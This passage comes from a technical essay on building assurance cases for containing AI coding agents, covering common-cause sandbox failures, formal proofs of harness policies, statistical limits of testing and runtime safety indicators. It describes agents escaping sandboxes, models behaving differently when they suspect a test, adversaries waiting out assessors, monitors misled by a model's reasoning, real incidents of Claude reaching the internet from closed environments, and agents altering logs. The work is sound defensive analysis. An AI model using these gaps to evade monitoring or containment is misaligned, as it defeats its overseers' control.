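In practice, two layers can fail for the same reason. Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each layer's failures comes from causes that defeat both layers at once. Such a cause occurs with probability β*p*, and each layer fails separately with probability (1−β)*p*. The probability that both fail is then about:

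(1−β)²*p*² + β*p*

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the figure for independent layers, and shared causes account for 93% of that total. A third layer would barely help if the same causes defeated it too, since the total would still be about 0.001. Reducing β to 0.01 would lower the total for two layers to about 0.0002.

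The formula applies only if each layer could block the effect alone, which is not true of the coding agent's isolated network and its proxy. If the isolation fails, traffic can avoid the proxy, and if the proxy fails, it can forward forbidden traffic. Either failure is enough, so with *p* = 0.01 the risk is about 0.02. Treating them as two independent layers would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 200.

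Evidence for β can start with a list of what the layers have in common. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* distinguishes root causes from coupling factors, which expose several components to the same cause. Two sandboxes on one machine may share a kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat both. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but an administrator might configure it and the other layer from the same file, or rely on the same false assumption about a permitted host for both. The list shows where to reduce β but does not give its value.

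Industrial engineers can estimate β in two ways. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist of 37 questions about design, operation and other topics, and engineers convert the score into an estimate. The questions reflect older industrial equipment, so they may not suit a sandbox that an agent is trying to escape. Researchers have also estimated β from failure records, and one Norwegian project reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from the oil and gas industry. Harness suppliers probably have far fewer records. To be 95% confident that β is below 0.1, a supplier would need records of 29 failures of one layer, with the other layer holding each time. The failures would have to be typical, and the layers could not have changed much in the meantime.

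A supplier could collect evidence faster by having separate teams attack each layer on its own and then trying every successful attack on the other layer. If two of forty such attacks worked on both layers, that would suggest a β of around 0.05 for attacks of that kind. The estimate would not cover attacks that neither team found.

An agent's skill can also make failures coincide, even if the layers share no component. Suppose nine tasks in ten use a weak model that gets through each layer with probability 0.001, and one in ten uses a capable model that does so with probability 0.091. The average *p* is still 0.01. Even if the layers fail independently for each model, both fail in about 0.00083 of tasks, roughly eight times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the averages. Looking only for shared components would miss this. If the customer switched entirely to the capable model, both layers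 would fail in about one task in 120.

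## Proving that the harness enforces its rules

Leaves 4, 8 and 12 of the coding agent's case are the claims that the sandbox, the proxy and the controller work correctly. Tests can support these claims only for the requests that testers try. A formal proof, which a computer checks step by step, can cover every possible request, including ones that only a much more capable model would make. Moon and Varshney's containment verification is a method for producing such proofs about harnesses.

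### Replacing the model with arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney write the harness in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. An empty procedure, called a havoc oracle, stands in for the AI model. Its declaration specifies only the type of action it returns, so Dafny accepts a proof only if it holds for every action of that type.

The type works like a fixed menu of actions with blanks to fill in. The menu for the coding agent's proxy might have a single entry, "fetch this file from this host". The model can fill in any host and any file, and can make any number of these requests in any order. It cannot request an upload, because the menu has no entry for one.

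The developer then describes an abstract machine that contains little beyond the policy. For the proxy, its state could be just the list of permitted hosts. When a fetch request arrives, the abstract machine either downloads from a listed host or refuses. A working proxy is much more complicated, with open connections, timeouts and retries. The last step is a refinement proof, which shows that the abstract machine could have done anything the working proxy does.

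Suppose a listed host redirects the proxy to an unlisted one, and the proxy follows the redirect without checking its list again. The abstract machine has no step that matches the resulting download, so the refinement proof fails. The developer learns of the bug even if no tester thought of redirects.

### The theorem

Let *m* be a state of the abstract machine, *f* one of its events and P(*m*, *a*, *f*, *m*′) its policy. For the implementation, *s* is a state, *e* is an event and Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is the boundary condition introduced earlier. Both machines take the same actions *a*. In every state, each machine must have a possible step for every action, and a refusal counts as a step.

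The theorem's first premise is that the abstract machine obeys its policy whatever actions arrive:

> For every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … and every run of the abstract machine on that sequence, P(*m*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i*.

The second premise is that the implementation refines the abstract machine. This requires a relation R that pairs states of the two machines and a relation Q that pairs their events, with three properties:

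- **Start:** (*m*₀, *s*₀) ∈ R, so the two starting states match.
- **Step:** If (*m*, *s*) ∈ R and the implementation can move from *s* to *s*′ on action *a* with event *e*, then the abstract machine can move from *m* to some *m*′ on the same action with some event *f*, such that (*m*′, *s*′) ∈ R and (*f*, *e*) ∈ Q.
- **Safety:** For any two steps matched in this way, P(*m*, *a*, *f*, *m*′) ⇒ Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′).

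The conclusion is:

> On every run of the implementation, whatever chooses the actions, Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i*.

The proof is by induction. The starting states match, and each step of the implementation has a matching abstract step that leads to matching states again. Any run of the implementation therefore has a parallel run of the abstract machine on the same actions. The parallel run obeys P at every step by the first premise, so the implementation also obeys P by the safety property.

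Without the safety property, a careless choice of Q could make the proof worthless. A developer could choose a Q that pairs a forbidden download with a refusal, and the first two properties might still hold. The safety property would fail, because the refusal satisfies P but the download violates Π.

The theorem is about events in a formal model. To apply it to running software, Moon and Varshney add the condition of effect exclusivity, which requires every outside effect to appear in the model as one of those events. Dafny cannot check this condition, because an effect that bypasses the interface is missing from the model that Dafny examines.

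### The PocketFlow study

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. They verified the loop that receives each action and decides what to do with it. The interface had four kinds of action, and the policy set three limits: the agent could read only files under its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

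Two Claude models did most of the writing in Moon and Varshney's pipeline. They read the framework's code, then wrote the policy, the abstract machine and the proofs. A model that can see the code might write a policy that only describes what the code already does, and any implementation would satisfy a policy written that way. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the step that wrote the policy.

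They ran the pipeline four times on two test workflows, with and without this barrier. One was an agent that reads files, and the other an agent that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Those times cover only the final check. Each run of the pipeline also used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that language models process).

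Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events. The guarantee applies only to this generated version, so a company that kept running the original PocketFlow code could not rely on it.

PocketFlow is far smaller than a commercial harness, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that an interface with dozens of actions would need more proof. Their result shows that the method can work, but not how much work it would take to apply it to a product like Claude Code.

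### A condition on an empty list

The pipeline started from a template with fields for the files read, the tools called and the number of steps. The document agent didn't fit this template because it recorded what it read in a field of its own and had its own list of permitted documents.

The barrier hid this mismatch from the model writing the policy. The resulting policy treated reading a document as a kind of tool call and required every document to be on the approved list. The names were misleading, but the rule still restricted the agent.

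Without the barrier, the model distinguished documents from tool calls, so it left the list of recorded tool calls unchanged at every step. The safety condition required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list. Because the list of recorded calls was always empty, the condition was always true, and would have been even if the agent had read every forbidden document.

Dafny accepted this proof, which also passed the three checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch bad specifications. The first check confirmed that the specification was valid Dafny. Of the other two, one removed most of the proof's content and the other planted a plausible error, and both confirmed that Dafny rejected the altered version. Both alterations affected the general structure of the proof, which was sound. Neither of these two checks tested whether each safety condition ever had anything to apply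 to.

Moon and Varshney propose adding that check. An ordinary test could also have exposed the problem, because anyone who ran the agent on one permitted document and looked at the list would have found it empty. An assurance case that cites a proof should probably include tests showing, for every condition, at least one permitted action that the condition allowed and one forbidden action that it stopped.

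This failure shows that a machine-checked proof can be irrelevant to the claim it supposedly supports. A reviewer who saw only "Dafny: all obligations verified" would have no reason to suspect the problem. The failure occurred in one workflow, so it does not show how common such failures are.

### What the proof still relies on

PocketFlow's proof doesn't support any leaf of the coding agent's case, because it concerns different software. But a supplier could apply the same method to the proxy and the controller, which both handle a small number of request types. The table shows where the result would go in the case and all the assumptions it would depend on.

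| Item | Status | Place in the coding agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| The program follows its policy for every action | Proved | Leaf 8 for the proxy, leaf 12 for the controller |
| Every outside effect passes through the checked interface | Trusted | The six "no bypass" leaves and the side-claim that there are only six routes |
| The policy expresses what people intended | Trusted | The definition of E, and the step from E to the formal policy |
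| Dafny's proof checker and compiler are correct | Trusted | Assumptions under leaves 8 and 12 |
| The Python runtime and the code that passes in the model's actions are correct | Trusted | Assumptions under leaves 7, 8, 11 and 12 |
| The operating system enforces its own rules | Trusted | Leaves 3 and 4, and an assumption under the leaves about the proxy and controller |
| The hardware works correctly | Trusted | An assumption under the top claim |

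"Trusted" here means only that the proof relies on the item without proving it. The assurance case can still support it with tests or inspections, and the supplier has to keep monitoring it while the agent is in use.

Even a simple policy needs careful reading. The file rule in the PocketFlow proof requires that each path "starts with" the workspace folder. If that means an ordinary text comparison, a path in "/work/repo-old" satisfies the rule for "/work/repo", even though the two folders are different. Other code might prevent this by putting paths into a standard form first, but that code would then belong in the table too.

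The code that turns the model's text into an action doesn't have to be trusted to read every request correctly. If it misreads a request to fetch one package as a request to fetch another, the proxy still applies its policy to the request it receives. A flaw that let the model's text take control of this code would be much worse, because the agent could then act without going through the checked interface.

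### Why a shell empties the guarantee

Suppose a harness offers the model a tool called "shell", and the policy approves it. A proof could show that the agent calls only approved tools. Any shell command would satisfy this policy, including one that deletes the repository. The theorem would be true, but it wouldn't restrict what the agent does inside the shell, where nearly everything the company cares about would happen.

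A policy that examined the command's text would have to reject many harmless commands or accept some harmful ones, because no general procedure can work out from a program's text everything the program will do. This limit follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

Replacing the shell with narrower actions helps less than it seems to. Even an agent that can execute only the project's tests can run shell commands by writing them into the test files.

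For the coding agent, a proof about the harness's action menu would therefore give little assurance about files and processes. But system calls are also a fixed menu, so the same kind of argument could in principle apply to the kernel, one level down.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

Researchers have already verified a kernel called seL4 in this way. It is a microkernel, which handles only basic jobs such as keeping programs' memory separate and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. A machine-checked proof shows that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what the specification requires for every input. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

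The kernel's developers list everything the proofs take for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The developers correctly identified all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally.
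- No device overwrites memory without going through the processor's protections.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could travel.

Like Moon and Varshney's list, this one relies on the hardware and requires a form of effect exclusivity. Many devices, including most network cards, can read and write memory directly, without going through the kernel, so the seL4 developers require formally verified drivers for them. A containment case built on seL4 would have to address this from the start, because the coding agent's proxy needs a network card.

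seL4's proofs go further than Moon and Varshney's on the compiler. On some processor types, automatic tools check that the compiled program matches the C code, so a compiler bug could not silently invalidate the result. Moon and Varshney trust Dafny's compiler and test its output.

The last assumption is that the model includes every channel, but the developers write, "We know this not to be the case." Their proof covers stored data inside the kernel but not timing, so the coding agent's assurance case would still need its exception for side channels.

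The properties also depend on the platform and settings. seL4's developers publish a list of verified configurations, and a customer who runs the kernel in any other configuration may lose some of the guarantees. Configuration C would have to specify one from the list.

Coding agents normally run on Linux, which is thousands of times larger than seL4 and has no comparable proof. Moon and Varshney cite a flaw that let ordinary programs gain administrator privileges and had been in Linux for nearly a decade when it was disclosed in April 2026. A supplier could run the agent's whole Linux system as one compartment on top of seL4, so that a Linux flaw would not by itself give the agent access to the proxy. But the supplier would then depend on the software that runs Linux inside the compartment.

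### Cheaper proofs

Twenty person-years is far too much work for a harness that changes every few weeks, but AI has recently made proofs much less laborious. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

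The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test already specifies what should not happen, so the team could turn it into a statement to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of 239 test programs, that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Rocq, a long-established proof assistant, checked the proofs.

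The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) took a few weeks and total about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because machine-written proofs about individual processor instructions are very long and the properties proved for the libraries are much weaker than seL4's. Still, a proof for a proxy could be realistic if it takes weeks, but not if it takes decades of labour.

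These proofs could help with leaf 7 of the coding agent's case. The proxy parses requests that the agent writes, and a memory error in the parsing code might let the agent take over the proxy. Proving that no request can cause such an error would rule out this way of tampering with the proxy.

However, a library that has been proven not to crash can still return the wrong answer, so a proxy built from such libraries could compare hostnames incorrectly. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language article on the project, reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the compression method zlib follows the method's published specification. A proxy would need this stronger kind of proof for leaf 8.

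The proofs also apply only to the test programs' entry points, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found, so those proofs would not apply to a company using an unpatched release.

The programs were compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few developers' computers use. A different compiler output needs its own proof, even if the source code is the same. Other teams have started to verify programs for more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on the x86 processors found in most servers and many laptops. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the core library of the messaging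 app Signal on 64-bit Arm processors, without changing the library's code.

AI is already finding bugs in agent software this way. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a Claude model translate Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into formal languages, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this result but point out that it doesn't show the toolkit is correct. If a model reads the code and writes its own formal version, the proof applies only to that version, and the model may have left out an error path or misunderstood what the code was for.

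Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in arguing that experts are still needed, but they cite independent evidence. In one benchmark, formal descriptions written by leading models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code. When asked to describe how one widely used database keeps its copies in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the description from the original research paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with the database.

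They also give an example that resembles PocketFlow's empty list. A translation tool received the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The tool wrote a formal version in which *x* had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version never applied to anything and was easy to prove.

A partial remedy is to run the formal version and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This catches some mistakes in the translation, but it doesn't catch a policy that permits the wrong thing, so a person still has to read the policy.

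The amount people have to read varies widely from proof to proof. A computer can check the Signal proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust the specifications and processor rules that the proofs depend on, which total about 26,000 lines. Other projects can reuse the processor rules. A package proxy's policy might fit on a page, so leaf 8 is probably the best place for a harness supplier to try a proof first.

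## Whether the evidence supports the claims, now and after changes

A proof about the proxy covers only the version the supplier proved. The other leaves of the coding agent's case depend mainly on tests, logs and inspections, and each of these is narrower than the claim it supports. For example, a log might show that the proxy refused 500 requests on one day in March, but the claim in leaf 8 is that the proxy forwards only the package downloads in E. The author has to justify the step from the log to the claim, and may have to justify it again after a change to the harness.

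### What a test measures and what a claim needs

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides this step in two. The evidence first supports a claim about "something measured", which describes what the testers did and saw. That claim then supports a claim about "something useful", which the rest of the case needs. For the proxy, the measured claim could be "version 3.1 refused all 500 test requests to unlisted hosts", and the useful claim would be leaf 8. The second step needs its own justification, usually a general account of why this kind of test reveals this kind of fault.

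They illustrate the difference with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft, so it counted the bullet holes in planes that came back from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines had 1.11. The count covered only planes that had survived, so it showed where a plane could take hits and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were fewer holes, rather than on the fuselage, as the count had seemed to suggest.

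A sandbox's log of blocked actions records only attempts that reached the check, so an action that bypassed the sandbox leaves no entry. A supplier who reinforces the sandbox where the log shows the most blocked actions may be working on its strongest part. An assurance case that claims no action can bypass the sandbox needs evidence from another source, such as a recording of all traffic leaving the machine.

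Evidence can also support a claim that joins two statements without supporting both of them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of drawing an ace, which gives some support to the claim that the card is the ace of hearts, and so both an ace and red, even though an ace is no more likely than any other card to be red. They therefore want evidence for every part of a compound claim. Leaf 2 is the claim that every process the agent starts runs in the sandbox and stops when the task ends. A process list recorded during the task supports only the first part.

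### Where evidence and claim come apart

A test of the wrong version is easy to mistake for good evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a team that defends its way of judging test results by citing extensive checks against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed even a little, those checks give no information about the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence is worthless unless more is known about what changed. Similarly, if a new release of the proxy handles redirects differently, last month's refusal log cannot support a claim about redirects. It supports the rest of leaf 8 only if someone shows that the change affected nothing else.

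The environment can matter as much as the version. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation, and found that using ChatGPT's production harness and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A result from either setting would be a poor guide to the other. Anthropic had a related problem when testing newer models in a simulated copy of an earlier incident. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Containment boundaries also depend on their environment. A sandbox might pass every test on a fresh machine but fail to start on a laptop with an older kernel.

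Testers may also simulate too weak an attacker. In the prompt injection benchmark, a hundred adaptive attempts raised the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 from about 0.1% to 5–6%. Most of that increase requires only repetition, since a hundred independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time. The measured figure is lower, perhaps because the attack never works on some of the benchmark's tasks. A supplier who cites only the single-attempt rate has not tested against an attacker that keeps trying after a failure, as a coding agent in a loop does.

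Evidence sometimes measures a substitute for the thing that matters. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, planted faults in components and at first measured each fault's size by how much of the component's definition it changed. A measure based on traffic predicted the results better. A harness supplier could make the same mistake by reporting that its tests covered 95% of the proxy's rules, if the other 5% handle the unusual requests that an agent is most likely to exploit.

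Finally, a search may be unable to find the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a puzzle about the claim "all ravens are black". Logically, this is the same as "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to support it. One sensible reply is that only observations of ravens should count. By that reasoning, if the agent never asked for an unlisted host, a log of 10,000 forwarded requests, all to listed hosts, doesn't support the claim that requests to unlisted hosts are blocked.

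### What a run without failures can show

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get a forbidden request through the proxy, and all of them fail. If the true rate at which the proxy lets such requests through is *p*, the chance of this result is (1−*p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1−*p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 attempts with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. A single failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 29,956 attempts, all without a failure.

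Small samples give very weak bounds on error rates. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, an evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, which allows a true false-alarm rate as high as 13.9%. The paper therefore reports an upper limit on the rate for components like those sampled, and does not conclude that the evaluator never raises false alarms.

Even the larger samples are weak evidence of containment, because an agent may run far more commands than the testers did. The top claim allows no exceptions, but no number of clean trials can reduce the upper bound on the failure rate to zero.

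A clean result is also uninformative if the test was too small to find failures at the rate that matters, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows. Suppose the supplier can tolerate one failure in 10,000 and runs 3,000 tests. A sandbox that fails twice that often would still pass all 3,000 about 55% of the time. The measured failure rate also depends on what the testers count as a failure. If their script only checks whether a file appeared outside the repository, it will record an unauthorised network connection as a pass.

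Aircraft makers must show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low to establish by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the tests would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Manufacturers instead start with well-founded confidence in the design. If they are already 95% sure that the software has no critical faults, *n* hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. They can then put a few aircraft into service and use that experience to justify flying more of them.

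A harness supplier could copy this approach by proving the proxy's policy, releasing the harness to a few customers and expanding slowly. However, each significant update makes the earlier hours of operation less relevant.

### When the agent chooses the trials

The formula assumes that testers draw their trials independently from the same mix of requests that the proxy will receive in use. An agent with a task to finish breaks both parts of this assumption, because it chooses its requests and uses each result to choose the next. If the proxy mishandles one in a million possible requests, thirty thousand random requests would reveal the fault only about 3% of the time. An agent that reads the proxy's error messages or its public source code might find it in a few dozen tries.

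Evidence about a model's behaviour is also limited because the model may act differently when a situation looks like a test. The *Red-Team Evaluations* paper explains that if the model follows a single policy in all such situations, that policy limits how much any number of trials can reveal. Three hundred clean runs could then provide little more evidence than one.

An adversary that knows when an assessor will stop looking can wait until then to attack. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports an experiment with banking tasks in which the assessor issued a certificate about the violation rate after nine trials. Of the 31 later trials that produced a usable result, 11 ended in a security violation.

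The proxy is ordinary software, so it should treat a request the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Testers can therefore list the kinds of request and try each one, without estimating how often an agent will send a dangerous request. Six request methods, five ways of writing a host's address, four ports and three types of redirect make 360 combinations, few enough to test for every release. Passing these tests supports the claim that the proxy handles each listed combination correctly. The case still needs a side-claim that no other feature of a request affects how the proxy handles it.

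Adversarial testers can look for exceptions to that side-claim, and their report should state how hard they tried. For example, they might write, "An agent running this model searched for 200 hours, with the source code, and found nothing." A customer can compare this with its own use. A company that runs a thousand agents for eight hours a day gives them 8,000 hours daily to find a gap.

### How far a passed test should change a reviewer's mind

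A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite:

Likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence neither supports nor weakens the claim, because the evidence was equally likely whether the claim was true or false. A reviewer updates the odds in favour of the claim by multiplying them by the ratio. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio to weigh evidence while breaking codes in the Second World War. Bloomfield and Rushby include it among the measures they recommend for assurance cases.

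Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident that the sandbox blocks every write outside the repository. Testers then run 500 ordinary commands that would write elsewhere, and the sandbox blocks them all. A sound sandbox would pass this test 99% of the time, allowing for occasional faults in the test. But a sandbox with a gap would probably pass too, because its developers would already have fixed any gap that ordinary commands reveal. If a sandbox with a gap would pass 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. The odds that the sandbox is sound rise from 2.33 to 2.43, which raises the reviewer's confidence from 70% to 71%.

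A harder test might try every system call that can change a file, in unusual combinations. If a sandbox with a gap would pass this test only 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.95 and the reviewer's confidence rises to 92%. Both test reports could still contain the sentence "all attempts blocked".

Failing the easy test is more informative than passing it. A sound sandbox has a 1% chance of failing and one with a gap has a 5% chance, so a failure would lower the reviewer's confidence to 32%. Repeating the test after a pass adds almost nothing, since a sandbox that passed once would very likely pass again. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend seeking a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the source code, that would seem unlikely if the claim were false, even to someone who already knows the test results.

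The percentages in this example are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting numbers on such judgements. But a supplier could measure one of the percentages by planting a different gap in each of 40 copies of the sandbox and running the test on every copy. If 38 copies passed, the test would miss about 95% of gaps like those. The real miss rate is probably higher, because gaps that nobody thought to plant may also be the hardest to find.

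### The event that a review missed

The same reasoning applies to a search through old records. Finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have found something.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity evaluations for incidents in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic discovered a set of runs with internet access that its search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. The company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and its review rested on the false premise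 that the agent had found them all.

The review was large, but even a perfect reading of its 141,006 transcripts could not reveal an event recorded in a transcript outside that set. Raftari concludes that an audit is only as credible as its coverage. He wants organisations to show that their transcripts are complete, their logs intact and their searches sensitive enough, and to have someone independent check the result. The share of events a review finds is its coverage multiplied by its sensitivity, so a review that covers 90% of the records and recognises 90% of the events in them will find 81% of all events.

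Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the first review, and recovering known incidents is a sensible check. However, finding all four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that finds only 47% of such events. The people who designed the search also knew what the four incidents looked like.

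A transcript can mislead a model that reviews it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on an incident in which the monitored model had kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of that model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The coding agent's supplier could check for missing records by comparing the number of transcripts with an independent count of tasks, such as billing records. To test how reliably reviewers catch violations, it could add staged violations to the transcripts without telling the reviewers which ones are staged.

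### Indicators that a claim has become false

Even good evidence can become outdated. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agentic systems, notes that traditional assurance cases assume that the product and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage every change. An agent's prompts, tools and model can all change, sometimes too fast for anyone to maintain the case by hand.

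UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, handles change with safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) contrasts these indicators with ordinary performance measures, such as how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with how often the car crashes.

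The number of requests that the coding agent's proxy blocks each day is also an ordinary performance measure. A rise could mean that the list of hosts has become stricter or that the agent is exploring, and neither would make a leaf false. The following measurements would be more useful:

| Leaf | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Processes, no bypass | Agent processes still running one minute after a task ends | None |
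| 5. Network, no bypass | Outgoing connections with no matching entry in the proxy's log | None |
| 7. Proxy, no tampering | Proxy files that differ from the approved release | None |
| 9. Shared services, no bypass | Unapproved programs that can read the agent's files | None |

A car's safety case may allow some incidents, such as one of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident then doesn't necessarily make the claim false, and the developer has to check the rate across the whole fleet. Leaf 5 has no such allowance, so one unexplained connection disproves it.

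Lagging indicators record harm after it has happened, while leading indicators warn of it beforehand. An unexplained connection is a lagging indicator because it may be a leak that has already occurred. An unapproved program that can read the agent's files is a leading one, since it can be removed before the agent writes anything harmful. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

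An indicator can show that a claim is false but not that it is true. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can fail while its indicator stays within the threshold, and that a large case has too many claims to monitor them all. They suggest "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. For example, if a secret leaked from the coding agent while every indicator on the leaves was normal, the supplier would know that the set of indicators was inadequate. The response to an indicator may also come too late. An agent can send out a password in less than a second, so an indicator that someone reads the next morning can only help prevent later leaks.

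The agent must also be unable to interfere with the monitoring, because an agent that could alter the log could keep the indicators at zero. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent rather than rely on the agent's own reports.

### Cases that update with the system

A dynamic safety case uses operating data to update its claims, or the confidence that people should have in them. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Zacchi, 2026) attaches indicators to claims and calculates how each measurement affects confidence in the rest of the argument. Subjective logic represents uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. Confidence grows gradually while the indicators stay within their thresholds and falls immediately when any indicator moves outside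 its threshold.

It is sensible for confidence to rise slowly and fall sharply, but a month without reported failures should raise it only if the indicators would have detected a failure. If the indicator for leaf 5 ignored name lookups, the calculated confidence would keep growing while data leaked through those lookups.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes automating most of the upkeep of an assurance case. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record of the property measured, the method, the result and the conditions under which it applies. The record also contains a hash of the tested file, a short code that changes whenever the file does. When a developer updates a component, the software finds every claim that depends on it, rechecks those claims and reuses stored results for the rest. It then blocks any release that violates the safety policy.

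For the coding agent, this would automatically catch evidence about the wrong version, because a test log for proxy 3.1 would not match the hash of proxy 3.2. It would not catch changes outside the supplier's files, such as a package registry adding an upload function or a researcher publishing a new attack, because these don't alter any hash. Evidence that depends on such outside conditions needs an expiry date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls for timestamps on all evidence, which would at least show how old it is.

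Zhao illustrates the idea with one example, a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95, and the developer adds 2,000 with a score of 0.80. The software calculates a combined score of 0.92 without a new test. Later, the share of live answers with factual errors rises from 2% to 5%, and the software restores the previous version of the chatbot.

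An average is reasonable for accuracy but would be misleading for containment. If 98 of a harness's 100 tools run inside the boundary, the average is 98%, but the agent can still act outside the boundary by using the other two. Zhao's software also allows other ways of combining results, such as taking the lowest, but someone has to choose the right one. The software can confirm that a required test exists and passed, but someone still has to judge whether the test was relevant. Zhao suggests signed expert reviews for properties that are hard to measure, and such a review would be a good way to assess a test's relevance.

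### Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine

An update that doesn't change a component's interface may need only local rechecking, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), while a change to the boundary can invalidate several claims at once. Anthropic changed Claude Cowork's boundary when it moved the main loop and local tool servers out of the virtual machine.

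Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections of any code the agent runs. This is a good reason to keep the existing evidence about the virtual machine. But a claim about the whole agent also needs evidence about the loop and the tool servers. The table applies the twelve leaves to Cowork, with the virtual machine in place of the sandbox and the loop as part of the controller.

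| Leaf | Evidence after the move |
|---|---|
| 1. Files, no bypass | New: which files the loop and tool servers can reach directly |
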